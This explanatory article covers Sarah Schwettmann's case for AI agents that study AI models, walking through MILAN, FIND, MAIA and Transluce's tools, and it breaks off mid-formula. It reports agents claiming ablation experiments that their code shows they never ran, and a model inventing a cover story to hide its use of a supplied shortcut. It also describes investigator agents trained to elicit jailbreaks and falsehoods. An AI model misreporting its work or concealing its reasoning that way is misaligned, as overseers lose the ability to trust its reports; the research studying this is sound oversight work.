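# Sarah Schwettmann's case for using AI to understand AI systems

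## What does Sarah Schwettmann argue about understanding AI systems?

Sarah Schwettmann researches interpretability, the study of what trained AI models have learned and how they produce their outputs. She argues that people can keep up with AI systems only if AI does much of the work of studying them. AI agents would form hypotheses about a model, run experiments on it and report their findings to humans.

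The need arises because an AI system's behaviour comes out of its training. Developers choose the network and the training process, but nobody writes the behaviour line by line. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026). So companies still learn much of what a model does by giving it tasks and watching. Longreads, summarising a *Wired* feature by Steven Levy in *Why AI Breaks Bad* (2025), said that models were improving much faster than the efforts to understand them.

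Schwettmann did her doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, defended it in August 2021, and then worked on interpretability at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). In October 2024 she and Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of statistics and computer science at Berkeley, launched Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. She is its chief scientist, according to *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, a mentor page for the MATS research training programme, where she gives her subject as intelligence in "artificial (and previously, biological) neural networks".

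### A small experiment on one neuron

A neural network consists of many simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, that changes with the input. Some neurons respond strongly to one recognisable kind of thing, and interpretability researchers often try to find out what a given neuron responds to.

Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, describes how an agent might work out what a neuron responds to. The agent is a language model (a network trained to produce text) with tools for running tests. It has black-box access to the neuron, so it can choose inputs and see outputs but not what happens in between. It tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", and "car" gives the highest response. The neuron could be responding to cars specifically or to transport in general, so the agent tries planes and boats. It then reports that the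 neuron is selective for road transport, not air or sea travel.

The researchers had written this neuron themselves to imitate a real one, so they knew the right answer was ground transportation. The agent's answer was close but differed on trains, and testing one more word would have improved it.

Schwettmann and her colleagues call such a system an automated interpretability agent. It can study a single neuron, as here, or a whole AI model, called the subject model.

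### The argument, premise by premise

Schwettmann explained her reasoning most concisely in a 2024 research statement on MIT's *Sarah Schwettmann* page for Rising Stars, a programme for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. Her argument, taken from that statement and the letter she and Steinhardt published when they launched Transluce, has roughly four premises.

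1. **Answering a new question about a model takes experts a great deal of labour.** Suppose someone wants to know whether a model treats job applicants differently by sex. A researcher has to turn that into something measurable, form hypotheses about where a difference might come from, build a dataset that would reveal it, and then use the results to refine the hypotheses. The next question needs most of this again. Schwettmann concludes that intensive auditing is "beyond the reach of most model users and providers".

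2. **Models grow in size and use faster than the supply of people who can study them.** The founders write that the world is adopting AI more quickly than any technology in recent memory, while current methods for understanding it still rely on significant manual labour. Steinhardt has since supplied a figure for size: Llama-3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has about 2.3 million neurons. If an expert needed only ten minutes for each, one pass through that single model would take about 190 working years.

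3. **Automated labelling scales but is rigid, and human experiment is flexible but slow.** Before the agents came programs that attach a description to each neuron, among them MILAN, which Schwettmann helped to build. Such a program can get through a large network. But, as she told Gordon, labelling neurons in vision models had required specialised models, trained on human data, that could do only that one task. A person can follow up a surprise or switch to a different kind of test, at the price of the labour in the first premise.

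4. **Agents can combine the two, and they improve as models improve.** The MIT statement describes agents that write their hypotheses as computer code and then look at inputs on which the hypotheses predict different things. In the example above, "plane" was such an input. One agent can take on many sorts of question, from why a model made a particular decision to what a group of neurons does or which inputs make the model fail.

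If all four claims hold, handing much of the investigation to AI looks like the only way for understanding to keep pace. The first three are reasons to want some kind of automation. The fourth is the reason to think this particular kind will work, and it is the one whose meaning has changed since 2024.

### The cavern and the bitter lesson

In their letter, signed "Jacob and Sarah", Transluce's founders base their case on the scale of AI systems. A network's activations are megabytes of arbitrary numbers, its possible behaviours multiply with the possible prompts, and its training data is about as large as the internet. The founders compare a person trying to understand all this to an explorer in a vast cavern, where teams of AI agents map the crevasses and give the explorer a sense of the overall structure, the individual parts and how they fit together.

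In this image, the cavern is far too big for one explorer, but the agents can learn from its contents, and a bigger cavern gives them more to learn from. The founders write that this puts them "on the right side of the bitter lesson".

The phrase comes from an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton about a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers built their own knowledge into programs by hand, and simpler methods that used more computing power repeatedly overtook those programs. For example, chess programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human ideas of good play. In *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an unsigned appeal to donors, Transluce asks how to apply the same lesson to understanding AI as well as to making it more capable. Interpretability by hand seems to resemble the hand-built programs in Sutton's essay, since each result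 depends on an expert's insight. If a model can learn from data how to explain AI systems, more data and computing power should produce better explanations.

Meeting that condition requires a way to score explanations, so that a model can be trained to produce better ones. In *Oversight Assistants*, an essay from the winter of 2025–26, Steinhardt argues that most of the relevant tasks are hard to solve but comparatively easy to check. For example, it is difficult to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but simple to confirm one that has been found. A description of a neuron likewise yields predictions about when the neuron will activate, which a program can compare with the recorded activations.

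The essay also exposes an ambiguity in the fourth premise. The agents in the Rising Stars statement are language models with tools, which suggests that they improve whenever somebody releases a better language model. Steinhardt thinks this is not enough. He writes that general-purpose assistants will not be superhuman at oversight until AI is superhuman in general, "which is too late". They may also be better at doing a task than at helping a human check it. He wants models trained specifically for oversight, so that they can improve at it faster than AI improves in general.

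He signed that essay alone, though he thanks Schwettmann for feedback, and her own later statements are consistent with it. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in November 2025, Schwettmann (2025) said that one of Transluce's founding ideas was that "we can keep pace with capabilities by training specialized oversight agents", using vast amounts of safety-relevant data. The 2024 letter had already mentioned training agents for this purpose. The argument now depends less on waiting for better general models and more on whether this specialised training works. This is compatible with the bitter lesson, because the agents specialise in a task but get their skill from data and computing power rather than from rules written by an expert.

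### The parallel with experimental neuroscience

Neither the Rising Stars statement nor the founders' letter mentions neuroscience, but journalists have compared the study of AI models to it. MIT CSAIL's July 2024 article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* has readers imagine investigating the human brain by manipulating its neurons one at a time, and notes that this is feasible in an artificial network. Quanta Magazine, in *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), likens studying a model through its answers to behavioural psychology and credits neuroscience with inspiring researchers to look inside the model. In her November 2025 talk, Schwettmann drew instead on the study of how complex systems fail. She cited Richard Cook's principle that operating without failures takes "intimate contact with failure", and inferred that overseers must keep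 measuring how close an AI system is to failing.

Her career does give the neuroscience comparison some substance. The abstract in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Sarah Schwettmann Thesis Defense* covers brains and artificial networks in one project. She tested the idea that people understand physical events by running something like a physics simulation in their heads. If they do, the brain should represent an object's mass in a form that stays the same when the scene changes. Schwettmann used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, to scan regions that earlier work had linked to intuitive physics. She found patterns of activity that carried information about mass and generalised across different scenes, materials, friction and motion.

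The same thesis introduced a model that describes patterns of artificial neuron activity in ordinary language. In it, Schwettmann objected that earlier attempts to interpret networks had searched only for concepts chosen in advance, which limited what they could find. She later criticised rigid labelling for much the same reason.

Interpretability agents and neuroscientists use similar methods, though this comparison is an interpretation and not a quotation. A neuroscientist chooses stimuli, records the responses, intervenes where possible, and revises the hypothesis. An interpretability agent can use words or images as stimuli and record the network's activations. If it has access to the inside of the network, it can also intervene, for instance by switching off a neuron. Schwettmann told MIT CSAIL that the agent MAIA could help find neurons with unwanted behaviours and remove those behaviours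 from a model.

But a network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. An fMRI scan blurs together the activity of many neurons, and when Schwettmann decoded mass, she could only read signals, with no way to alter one and see what followed. In a network, a researcher can read every activation. David Bau, who co-authored the early agent work with Schwettmann, stressed in a February 2026 session that researchers can observe "every single calculation", trace it, and ask what would have happened had it gone differently (Bau, 2026).

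Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a network almost exactly. A volunteer in a scanner gets tired and remembers the last trial, while the same network with the same input gives the same activations apart from small numerical differences. A lab can also run thousands of copies at once. For such reasons, the speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a FAR.AI talk on joint work with Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents, noting that most experiments need only a model and some computing power. Most of the differences from neuroscience therefore make automation easier. However, only people with access to the model's internals have this advantage, and outsiders who study a proprietary model can usually see little more than its answers.

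Complete access to the insides of AI systems has not produced an equally complete understanding of them either. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, points out that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than those researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot read out every neuron. The page attributes this partly to the age and funding of neuroscience. That explanation fits Schwettmann's case, since it amounts to saying that understandingoften depends on accumulated work. The page also takes the contrast as a sign that AI is hard to interpret, which fits her case less well.

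### Which premises are observations, and which are bets?

The first premise is a credible observation, since Schwettmann had done this work herself, but whether labour is the *main* obstacle is more open to dispute. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that attempts to explain models through their internal mechanisms have failed despite years of effort because they rest on a flawed assumption. It notes that Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading method for breaking activations down into more readable parts. If the critics are right, a thousand agents using the same methods would mostly reach the same failures sooner. Schwettmann's proposal partly answers this objection because her agents can also test behaviour from the outside, without any theory of the mechanism, although relying on such tests would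 give a shallower understanding of the model.

The second premise compares the growth of models with the supply of experts. Models are clearly growing, but neither the statement nor the letter gives a figure for the supply of experts. The work also may not have to grow in step with the number of neurons. Someone who wants to know whether a model flatters its users, for example, may never need to look at most of its neurons.

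Some direct evidence now supports the idea that agents add something to labelling by running experiments. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations of a model's internal features and tests them with targeted prompts. On Google's Gemma 2 models, the agent improved on explanations that an automated method had produced in a single step.

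The fourth premise, that the agents' results should improve as language models do, was always a bet. The first agents, which used language models from 2023, did better than earlier methods but, as Gordon reported in January 2024, still failed to describe almost half of the functions in FIND, the team's own test. Schwettmann was suitably tentative at the time, saying the agents "may be able to surface behaviors" that scientists would otherwise struggle to detect.

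A less obvious worry is whether the agents' findings can be trusted. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* reported agents that claimed to have done ablation studies, in which a researcher disables part of a model to see what changes, when their code showed they had not. He argued that automating the research will not advance the field unless evaluation is also automated to some extent, and that the tools to assess automated evaluators do not yet exist. If people have to verify each finding by hand, much of the labour described in the first premise returns as checking.

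Better agents would not necessarily be enough, since the models they study improve too. If an agent doubles in skill while its subject becomes four times harder to understand, the agent has lost ground. The argument therefore needs a claim about how fast agents improve relative to how fast models become harder to understand, and "improve as models improve" does not provide one. Transluce acknowledges this problem in its appeal to donors, saying that one way it could fail is by building a good engine for oversight that does not outpace AI development.

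## How did labelling neurons lead to agents that run experiments?

Between 2022 and 2024, Schwettmann and her colleagues at MIT published three papers that moved from labelling neurons to running experiments. MILAN describes the images that activate a neuron most. The agent that came with the FIND benchmark chooses its own inputs. MAIA can also create and edit images, which lets it check what causes a response. All three use models that are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

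### MILAN: a caption for each neuron

Earlier programs for labelling neurons in vision models (networks that process images) picked each label from a fixed list, a restriction Schwettmann criticised in her thesis. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) wanted to use free-form phrases instead. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. A list of objects might well include "grass" and "animal", but it would have no entry for grass near animals.

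MILAN represents a neuron by its exemplars, the 15 images that activate it most strongly, with the active region of each image marked. It then looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

log p(*d* | *E*) − log p(*d*)

where *E* is the set of exemplars. The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these image regions with *d*. The second measures how likely a person would be to use *d* for any neuron at all, so subtracting it penalises descriptions that fit almost everything.

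Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of people would describe the exemplars as "animals" and 6% as "grass near animals". An ordinary captioning program would choose "animals". But suppose people use "animals" for 5% of all neurons and "grass near animals" for only 0.1%. Then "animals" is twice as likely for this neuron as for neurons in general, while "grass near animals" is 60 times as likely. The scores are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 0.7 and 4.1, so the more specific label ranks higher.

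In practice the researchers gave the second term a weight of only 0.2, because the full penalty also discouraged common words such as "the" and produced clumsy phrases. The specific label would still score higher in this example, but by much less (−1.4 against −1.7).

MILAN estimates both probabilities with models that learned from human descriptions. The team collected 60,000 descriptions by asking three people to describe the exemplars for each of 20,000 neurons from seven vision models. They then trained MILAN on all but one of the networks and compared its labels for the remaining network with the human descriptions. They scored the labels with BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning.

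On four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38. NetDissect, which gives each neuron one concept from a fixed list, scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and a method that builds logical combinations of concepts never scored above 0.03. Captioning without the second term scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so on average the free-form captions contributed more to the improvement than the formula did. MILAN could also be badly wrong about things that were not in its training data. For example, it gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responded to brass instruments.

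Hernandez and colleagues put the labels to two practical uses:

- **Auditing.** Some developers blur the faces in their training images to protect privacy. The team used MILAN to search for face neurons in models trained on blurred images and in matching models trained on the originals. It found 142 in the blurred group and 213 in the other. Blurring had reduced the number of face neurons without getting rid of them, and a few of those that remained seemed to prefer female or Asian faces.
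- **Editing.** The team trained a classifier on photos, half of which had the correct answer written in the corner, and then tested it on photos with random words there. Accuracy was 58.8%, against 69.9% on ordinary photos. MILAN identified 300 neurons related to text, and deleting just 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. (The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers did not use the misleading photos to decide how many neurons to delete.)

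MILAN's main limitation is that it can only describe inputs someone has already chosen. If every example photo shows a man in a suit, the neuron might be responding to the tie, the collar or the chin, and captioning those photos can't show which. Finding out requires a new photo in which only one of these features changes.

### FIND: letting the agent choose the inputs

An agent that chooses its own inputs could, in principle, settle such questions. To test whether it can, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, which they don't for most neurons in real networks. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known answers: 1,000 on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model. It also introduced the first automated interpretability agent, which produced the road-transport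 example described earlier.

One of their functions returns a country's capital, unless the country is in South America. A test on it works roughly like this:

1. A language model called Vicuna plays the function. Its hidden instructions tell it to answer with the capital, or with "undefined" if the country is South American.
2. The agent has black-box access. It might try Japan, Mexico and Peru, and get back Tokyo, Mexico City and "undefined".
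3. Peru breaks the pattern, but the reason could be that it is in South America, that it is in the southern hemisphere, or that the function fails on Peru alone. A good agent would now try countries that separate these explanations. Australia is southern but not South American, and Argentina is both.
4. The agent writes its description.
5. A second copy of Vicuna, fine-tuned as a grader, reads the description alongside three input–output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the pair that fits best. It does this ten times. Two of the ten correct pairs are South American cases, such as Peru and "undefined".

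An agent loses few points for missing the exception, which is the interesting part of this function. An agent that never tried a South American country would report "gives the capital of a country" and could still score about eight out of ten. In a real model, the exception might be a group of people whom the model treats differently, which is often what an auditor wants to find.

The best agent used GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The researchers compared it with GPT-4 working only from a fixed set of example inputs, and with an agent that started from those examples and then ran its own tests. They call the fixed-input version "MILAN" because it follows the approach of the 2022 captioning system of that name, but it is a different system.

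| Function type | Agent alone | Fixed examples only | Agent starting from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (agent writes matching code) | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Text strings (agent writes matching code) | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Text strings (description) | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Concepts, such as road transport | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations, such as capitals | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

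Guessing would score about 0.33 in the three rows graded on descriptions. The best agent's overall failure rate was 48%.

The results for concepts fit poorly with the idea that agents should choose their own inputs. GPT-4 did much better when given ten words, two of them related to the hidden concept, than when it had to find its own, and letting it experiment afterwards added nothing. Schwettmann and colleagues explain that the agents tended to begin with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids or to the *New York Times*. Experiments did help with relations, where an agent has to find the edges of a rule, and the best results came from combining them with supplied examples.

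The agent could also run a good experiment and misread the result. For one numeric function, it tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs fell steeply between 5 and 8, but the agent reported that they fell between −6 and 0.

The agent's performance depended a lot on the language model. On concepts, it scored 0.39 with GPT-3.5 and 0.34 with Llama-2, which often made up outputs instead of running the function. These results are early support for the premise that agents improve as language models do, although they cover only a few models on artificial problems.

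### MAIA: tools for testing causes

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, took the agent back to images and gave it better equipment. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and writes short Python programs that call on several tools:

- retrieving the 15 photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that most activate the neuron
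- generating new images from a written prompt
- editing an image, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt
- asking a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the current hypotheses, to describe what the highlighted parts of some images have in common
- keeping a log of results for later experiments.

Retrieving photos gives MAIA the good starting point that the FIND agent had lacked. Generating and editing images lets it go beyond them.

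MIT CSAIL describes an experiment in which a user asks what a neuron detects. MAIA retrieves the photos that activate the neuron most strongly, which show people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. It lists facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations, and makes images to test each one separately. The neuron responds more strongly when MAIA adds a bow tie to a picture of a face. The face is supposed to stay the same, so this is evidence that the tie causes the response. MAIA's instructions are to keep revising and testing its hypotheses until it is confident, and only then to write a description and a short label.

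To test the labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of three vision models. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of them using the same tools as MAIA. For each label, a language model chose prompts for images that should activate the neuron if the label was right. An image generator produced the images, and the team measured how strongly they activated the neuron. MAIA's labels led to higher activations than MILAN's on all three models. Human labels did clearly better than MAIA's on one model, about the same on another and slightly worse on the third.

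In a second test, participants read a description of a neuron and chose which of four sets of images activated it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Depending on the model, they were right 65% to 79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 48% to 66% with MILAN's, and 70% to 85% with the human experts'. The experts' descriptions were still the most useful to people on all three models.

The team also built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct labels were known, such as one that responds to a dog only if there is a leash in the picture. Human judges who saw the correct label preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to an expert's 53% of the time.

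The MAIA paper acknowledges that the image editor sometimes fails to make the requested change, or changes other things too, and that MAIA then draws the wrong conclusion. MAIA also shows confirmation bias. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any of the retrieved photos had, and it settled on a label specific to that scene without testing others. The paper concludes that people still need to supervise MAIA.

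### Do agents beat simpler methods?

MAIA's own evaluation already showed that a method without experiments could do nearly as well on some models. The appendix compares MAIA with CLIP-Dissect as well as MILAN. CLIP-Dissect runs no experiments and uses a model trained on images and text to match a neuron's activations to a list of concepts. On two of the three vision models, its average activations were close to MAIA's, at 3.37 against 3.50 and 3.36 against 3.41. MAIA had a large lead only on the third.

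In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher comparison. They objected that earlier human studies had only tested whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most. A label can pass that test even if it doesn't describe the neuron's weaker activations, or if other images that match the label don't activate the neuron. They instead measured the correlation between the presence of the labelled concept and the neuron's activation across a whole set of images, where 1 would be a perfect match.

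Doing this in full would mean asking people about every image. The team instead chose the most informative images and accounted for raters' mistakes when combining the answers. They estimated that this cut the cost from $108,000 to $720. They tested five methods on 100 neurons in each of two vision models, with 90 images per label and two raters per image.

| Method | How it finds a label | Average correlation |
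|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits concepts to the neuron's full range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches activations to a list of concepts | 0.160 |
| MAIA | agent that runs experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | searches the labels that come with a dataset | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | language model summarises the top images | 0.120 |

MAIA performed about as well as two methods that run no experiments of its kind, and worse than two others. Labelling 100 neurons with it cost about $65 for one model and $116 for the other, even though the team had replaced GPT-4V with the cheaper and better GPT-4o. At those prices, labelling as many neurons as Llama-3.1 70B has (2.3 million) would cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.7 million. This is only a rough indication, because MAIA works on vision models and prices change, but it suggests that "scalable" overstates what MAIA could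 do in that form.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Oikarinen and his co-author Tsui-Wei Weng created the winner, Linear Explanations, as well as CLIP-Dissect, though they also helped to create Describe-and-Dissect, which came last. The measure also suits Linear Explanations, which aims to explain the full range of activations, whereas MAIA is prompted for the concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron and might do better with a different prompt. Still, the objection behind the measure seems right, since someone who relies on a label will also want to know when the neuron is inactive. All five correlations are low, so no method's short labels captured much of what these neurons do.

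The comparison does support the step from MILAN to MAIA. In an automated test that Oikarinen and colleagues used to choose the finalists, MAIA scored 0.140 and 0.150 on the two models, and MILAN 0.092 and 0.019. (MILAN's very low second score is partly unfair, because it expects a map of activations across the image and that model gave only one number per neuron.)

A newer method, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), keeps the experiments but replaces most of the agent's freedom with a fixed loop. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a scoreboard of concepts and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program adds the neuron's average activation to the scoreboard. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general concept, the highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label. For one neuron, the scoreboard began with "pool table"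 and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting".

Across six combinations of vision model and training data, pictures generated from LINE's label for a neuron activated that neuron more than random photos did about 95% of the time, against 84% for CLIP-Dissect. This test somewhat favours LINE, because LINE uses the same image generator as the test. On a correlation measure that needs no generated images, LINE scored highest overall, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect was small (0.047 against 0.041).

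LINE's results suggest that proposing and testing labels can help even without a large model directing the process. The benefit is limited, because the language model proposed the final label for only about a quarter of neurons, and the rest were given labels from the starting vocabulary. The results also do not show that a fixed loop works better than an agent that chooses its own steps, since Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include MAIA in their main comparison.

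The evidence so far does not show that agents beat simpler methods at labelling single neurons in vision models. The 2025 test is worth repeating with a current language model, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the argument for agents depends on their improving. Researchers have kept using the agent design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools to newer models and lets the agent reuse data from its earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label concepts and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds.

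MAIA was also meant to do more than label neurons. Unlike a captioning program, it can answer a different question if the user changes the prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this on a classifier that had learned to recognise four dog breeds partly by their backgrounds, because each breed usually appeared in the same kind of place. They asked MAIA which of 50 neurons responded to a breed regardless of background, and it picked 22. A simple classifier built on those 22 neurons was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original.

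When GPT-4V only captioned the top images, and the researchers kept the neurons whose captions mentioned dogs, accuracy was 69.0%. MAIA runs on the same language model, so this looks like decent evidence that the experiments helped. However, MAIA had explicit instructions to look for robustness and the captioner did not, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison also covers only one small network and one artificial dataset.

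MAIA's search for biases was more exploratory. The team asked it to find images that a classifier was likely to get wrong, and for "labrador retriever" it found that the classifier did worse on black labradors than on yellow ones. That is a useful lead for an auditor. The team cautioned that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence," so finding nothing would have been much less informative.

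## What has Transluce built, and does understanding improve with more computing power?

MAIA relied on a general-purpose model, GPT-4V, but researchers at Transluce increasingly train models specifically to study AI systems. Schwettmann is credited on the lab's 2024 neuron descriptions, its Monitor interface, the first paper on its investigator agents, and the 2025 paper on Predictive Concept Decoders, which answer questions about a model using its activations. Steinhardt alone is credited on the lab's 2026 plan for a "foundation model for oversight".

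### Describing every neuron in a language model

In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their method has three steps:

1. A program collects each neuron's exemplars, which are short passages of web text and chat.
2. A language model called the explainer reads 10 to 20 exemplars and proposes a description. It does this 25 times, with a different selection each time.
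3. Another model, the simulator, reads each description and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of some new passages. The description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations wins.

One neuron responded to the letters "ab" inside longer words. A description that listed fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while a vague one about technical information scored 0.01. The team also trained the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions, and it then wrote better ones with fewer attempts.

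In one way this was a step back towards MILAN, since the explainer can't choose its own inputs. But the whole job cost only about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, while MAIA had cost at least 65 cents per neuron on vision models. A human expert who described 100 of the neurons for comparison took 3.6 minutes over each. At that pace, one person would need about 14 working years to describe them all.

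The expert, who was one of the authors, could revise each description to raise its score but still averaged 0.55, against 0.61 for the automated descriptions. The simulator may have favoured the automated descriptions because it had been trained on machine-written ones. With a simulator that had no such training, the scores fell to 0.34 for the expert and 0.38 for the automated descriptions, so the small lead held up, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator. In his December 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt called the descriptions "at or slightly above human quality", which seems fair on this measure.

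The measure has limitations, though. Choi and colleagues warn that the simulator might learn to give high scores to descriptions that mean little to people. They also scored the descriptions mostly on passages that activate a neuron strongly, the same narrow test that Oikarinen and colleagues objected to in studies of vision models. And a description of what a neuron responds to doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

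### Monitor and the 9.11 mistake

Monitor, which Transluce released at the same time, uses the descriptions to group the neurons that matter for a model's answer. Users can see these neurons and strengthen or suppress a whole group.

In its best-known case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. The active neurons included some that Monitor linked to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. September 11 follows September 8, and verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 8. When the team suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

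Suppressing the neurons provides better evidence than their labels alone, because it shows that they contributed to the mistake. It doesn't show that "Bible verses" fully describes what they do. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, perhaps because one neuron can help represent several concepts. Suppressing such a neuron to fix one mistake may therefore disrupt something else the model does. The grouping was also unreliable and sometimes missed informative clusters.

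### Training the explainer end to end

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, argue that hand-designed agents are "bottlenecked by the capabilities of off-the-shelf models". The agents they cite are MAIA and the one from FIND, so Schwettmann was criticising her own earlier work. They instead train a model directly to predict the subject model's behaviour, since such predictions are easy to check.

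A Predictive Concept Decoder has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Training works as follows:

1. The subject model, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads a passage of web text.
2. The encoder reads its activations at 16 tokens (words or parts of words). For each token it compares the activations with 32,768 learned patterns, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest.
3. The decoder, an adapted copy of the subject model, receives those concepts and nothing else from the activations. It has to predict the next 16 tokens of the passage.
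4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the errors, so the encoder learns to pass on whatever is most useful.
5. The team then freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to answer questions, using cases where the subject model has assumed something about its user, such as marital status.

The short list of concepts is a deliberate bottleneck. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't pass along the answer. A person can also inspect the list by reading descriptions that the 2024 neuron method generates. The descriptions still need some interpretation. For example, when the subject model inferred that a user was a man, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

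Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could reveal things the subject model wouldn't report about itself. One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with requests it would normally refuse. The decoder had to identify the harmful request from the activations alone. On a jailbreak that hid the request inside a story about a dream, it succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method succeeded less than 30% of the time. Those methods included asking the subject model directly and using LatentQA, a similar decoder without the bottleneck.

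In another test, the subject model had to name a large prime number and received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When the researchers asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever mathematical method. The decoder was much better at revealing the shortcut.

But the decoder did best on the hints when the researchers removed the bottleneck at test time and gave it the full activations. On the most complicated jailbreak, this more than tripled its success. Without the bottleneck, an auditor has no short list to inspect, so the more accurate answers in these cases were harder to check.

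The bottleneck is most useful when the decoder gives a surprising answer. The subject model usually cites the user's safety when it refuses harmful requests, but when the team asked why it refuses, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the active concepts included one whose description mentions legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support, but it looks fairly weak because the description also mentions full stops, and a concept that responds partly to punctuation could be active on many harmless prompts.

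The evidence is stronger for decimal comparisons. On questions like whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were active in over 90%. The Monitor experiment had already shown that suppressing date neurons corrects the error.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, whose author also worked on the decoder paper, makes the broader case. Some researchers want a complete account of a network from the bottom up, which the paper describes as indirect and possibly unattainable. It criticizes others, who work on measurable safety problems, for paying too little attention to how parts combine. Training an assistant on a measurable task, while keeping its results useful to humans, is meant to draw on both approaches.

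### Finding behaviour that almost never happens

A decoder answers someone's question about a particular input, while Transluce's investigator agents search for inputs. Given a description of a behaviour, an investigator writes prompts that might bring it out in a subject model.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator agents partly on examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The investigators succeeded on every item in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They also got subject models to produce specified falsehoods 85% of the time.

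Reinforcement learning works poorly when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a prompt produces some harmful behaviour in 1 of every 10,000 responses. An investigator that samples 100 responses has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If it finds a prompt that is ten times as effective, it still has a 90% chance of seeing none. Both prompts usually get no reward, so training rarely reinforces the better one.

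Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025) with the propensity bound, or PRBO. They bring in a helper model that shows the behaviour readily, and ask how likely the subject model would have been to write what the helper wrote. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives their reward for a prompt *x* and a helper's response *y* as

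λ*S*(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

*S* is a judge's score for how well the response fits the description of the behaviour, and λ sets how much that score counts. *p* is the probability that the subject model would write this response, and *q* is the probability that the helper would. The reward is therefore low if the subject model would hardly ever give the helper's response.

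The bound concerns the average of this reward over the helper's responses:

average reward ≤ log E[exp(λ*S*)]

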